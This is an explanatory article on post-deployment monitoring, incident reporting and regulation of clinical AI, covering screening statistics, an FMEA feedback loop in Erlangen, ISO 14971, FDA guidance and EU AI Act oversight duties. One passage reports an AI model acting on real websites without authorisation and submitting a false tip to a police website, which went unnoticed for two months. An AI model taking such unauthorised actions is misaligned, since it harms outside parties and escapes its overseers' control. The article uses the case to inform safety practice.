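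Random checks don't work for rare misses. In England, only about one woman in 5,000 gets a normal screening result and then develops an interval cancer that most readers would have caught. An English unit that screens 20,000 women in a year would expect about four such cancers among them over the next three years. Even if the miss rate hadn't changed, chance alone would produce eight or more about one time in 20. A single unit will learn very little from its own interval cancers, so several units that use the same model would have to combine their figures.

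Hospitals have little established practice to copy. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews of clinical AI. The reviews consistently recommended monitoring after deployment, but there were few agreed methods or thresholds for action and little evidence from systems in routine use. A sensible minimum is to decide before deployment what change in each monitored figure will trigger a response, who will respond, and how to return to the earlier version or work without the model.

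### Reporting what goes wrong

Staff notice problems that monitoring figures don't cover, but they may not connect them with AI. Two American health systems described how they deal with this at a March 2026 event covered by Healthcare Innovation. Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, is adding a box to its existing safety report form for staff to indicate that an algorithm was involved. Clinicians who understand AI then help to investigate. MedStar Health has a similar option, but Raj Ratwani called it a "weak solution" because staff may blame something else for a problem that the AI caused. MedStar is also working towards testing its AI tools at regular intervals.

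Connecting the report form to the list of failure modes is a more direct way to keep an analysis current. Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, did this in a radiotherapy department in Erlangen, Germany. Staff who reported an incident saw a button for each failure predicted at the relevant step and another for a new issue. They submitted 304 reports in 15 months, which led the department to add 16 failure modes to the 23 in the original FMEA for this process. In one of the additions, a tumour-outlining research model marked harmless tissue as a target for radiation.

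Staff never reported 12 of the 23 original failures. The department kept them all and did not lower any frequency rating for lack of reports, because a failure could have happened without anyone reporting it. Other hospitals would be wise to do the same, particularly for AI model failures that leave no visible sign.

Reports also need a count of how often the failure could have happened. The Erlangen staff submitted 34 reports about 58,313 treatment sessions and 17 about 3,388 scans. Treatment had twice as many reports, but its rate per session was about a ninth of the rate per scan. For AI agents, Pan and colleagues suggest counting hours of work or uses of a tool.

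An agent can also cause harm outside the organisation that runs it, where no staff will see it. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on cases in which its Claude models had acted on real websites without authorisation. In July one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

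Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which prevents this kind of error instead of relying on someone to find it. A team that can't cut off access should estimate how long an unauthorised action could go unnoticed. If that could be two months, the team can learn from the error by reviewing the agent's logs, but the review is not a barrier against it.

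### What the rules require

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, already contains much of this. The current edition, from 2019, requires manufacturers to consider hazards in normal use, which an ordinary FMEA does not cover, as well as hazards after a fault. They must verify that each safety measure is in place and works, and keep collecting information once the device is on sale. The standard ranks safe design first, then protective devices, then warnings and instructions. A 2023 guide, BS/AAMI 34971, explains how to apply it to machine learning, including problems such as biased data and too much trust in the output. The standard is addressed to manufacturers, so a hospital that changes how its staff use a model has to do its own analysis.

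Under guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a plan that describes the changes it intends to make to its AI and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. Users of an AI with such a plan have reason to ask the supplier which changes are coming.

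A 2016 FDA guidance document recommends testing a device with at least 15 people from each group of users. A test of that size is good for finding confusing screens but much less useful for measuring how often users catch an error. Even if all 15 people catch it, up to about 18% of users might still miss it.

The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit rule about people as barriers. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

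These duties were due to start in August 2026 for some high-risk systems and in August 2027 for others. An amendment postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The Act put medical devices in this group, but their manufacturers still have to manage risks and monitor their products under the existing medical device rules.

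Article 14 does not set a minimum catch rate or specify how to measure one. A manufacturer could provide a stop button and a warning about automation bias, and a hospital could train its staff on both, without anyone knowing how many of the model's errors the staff catch.
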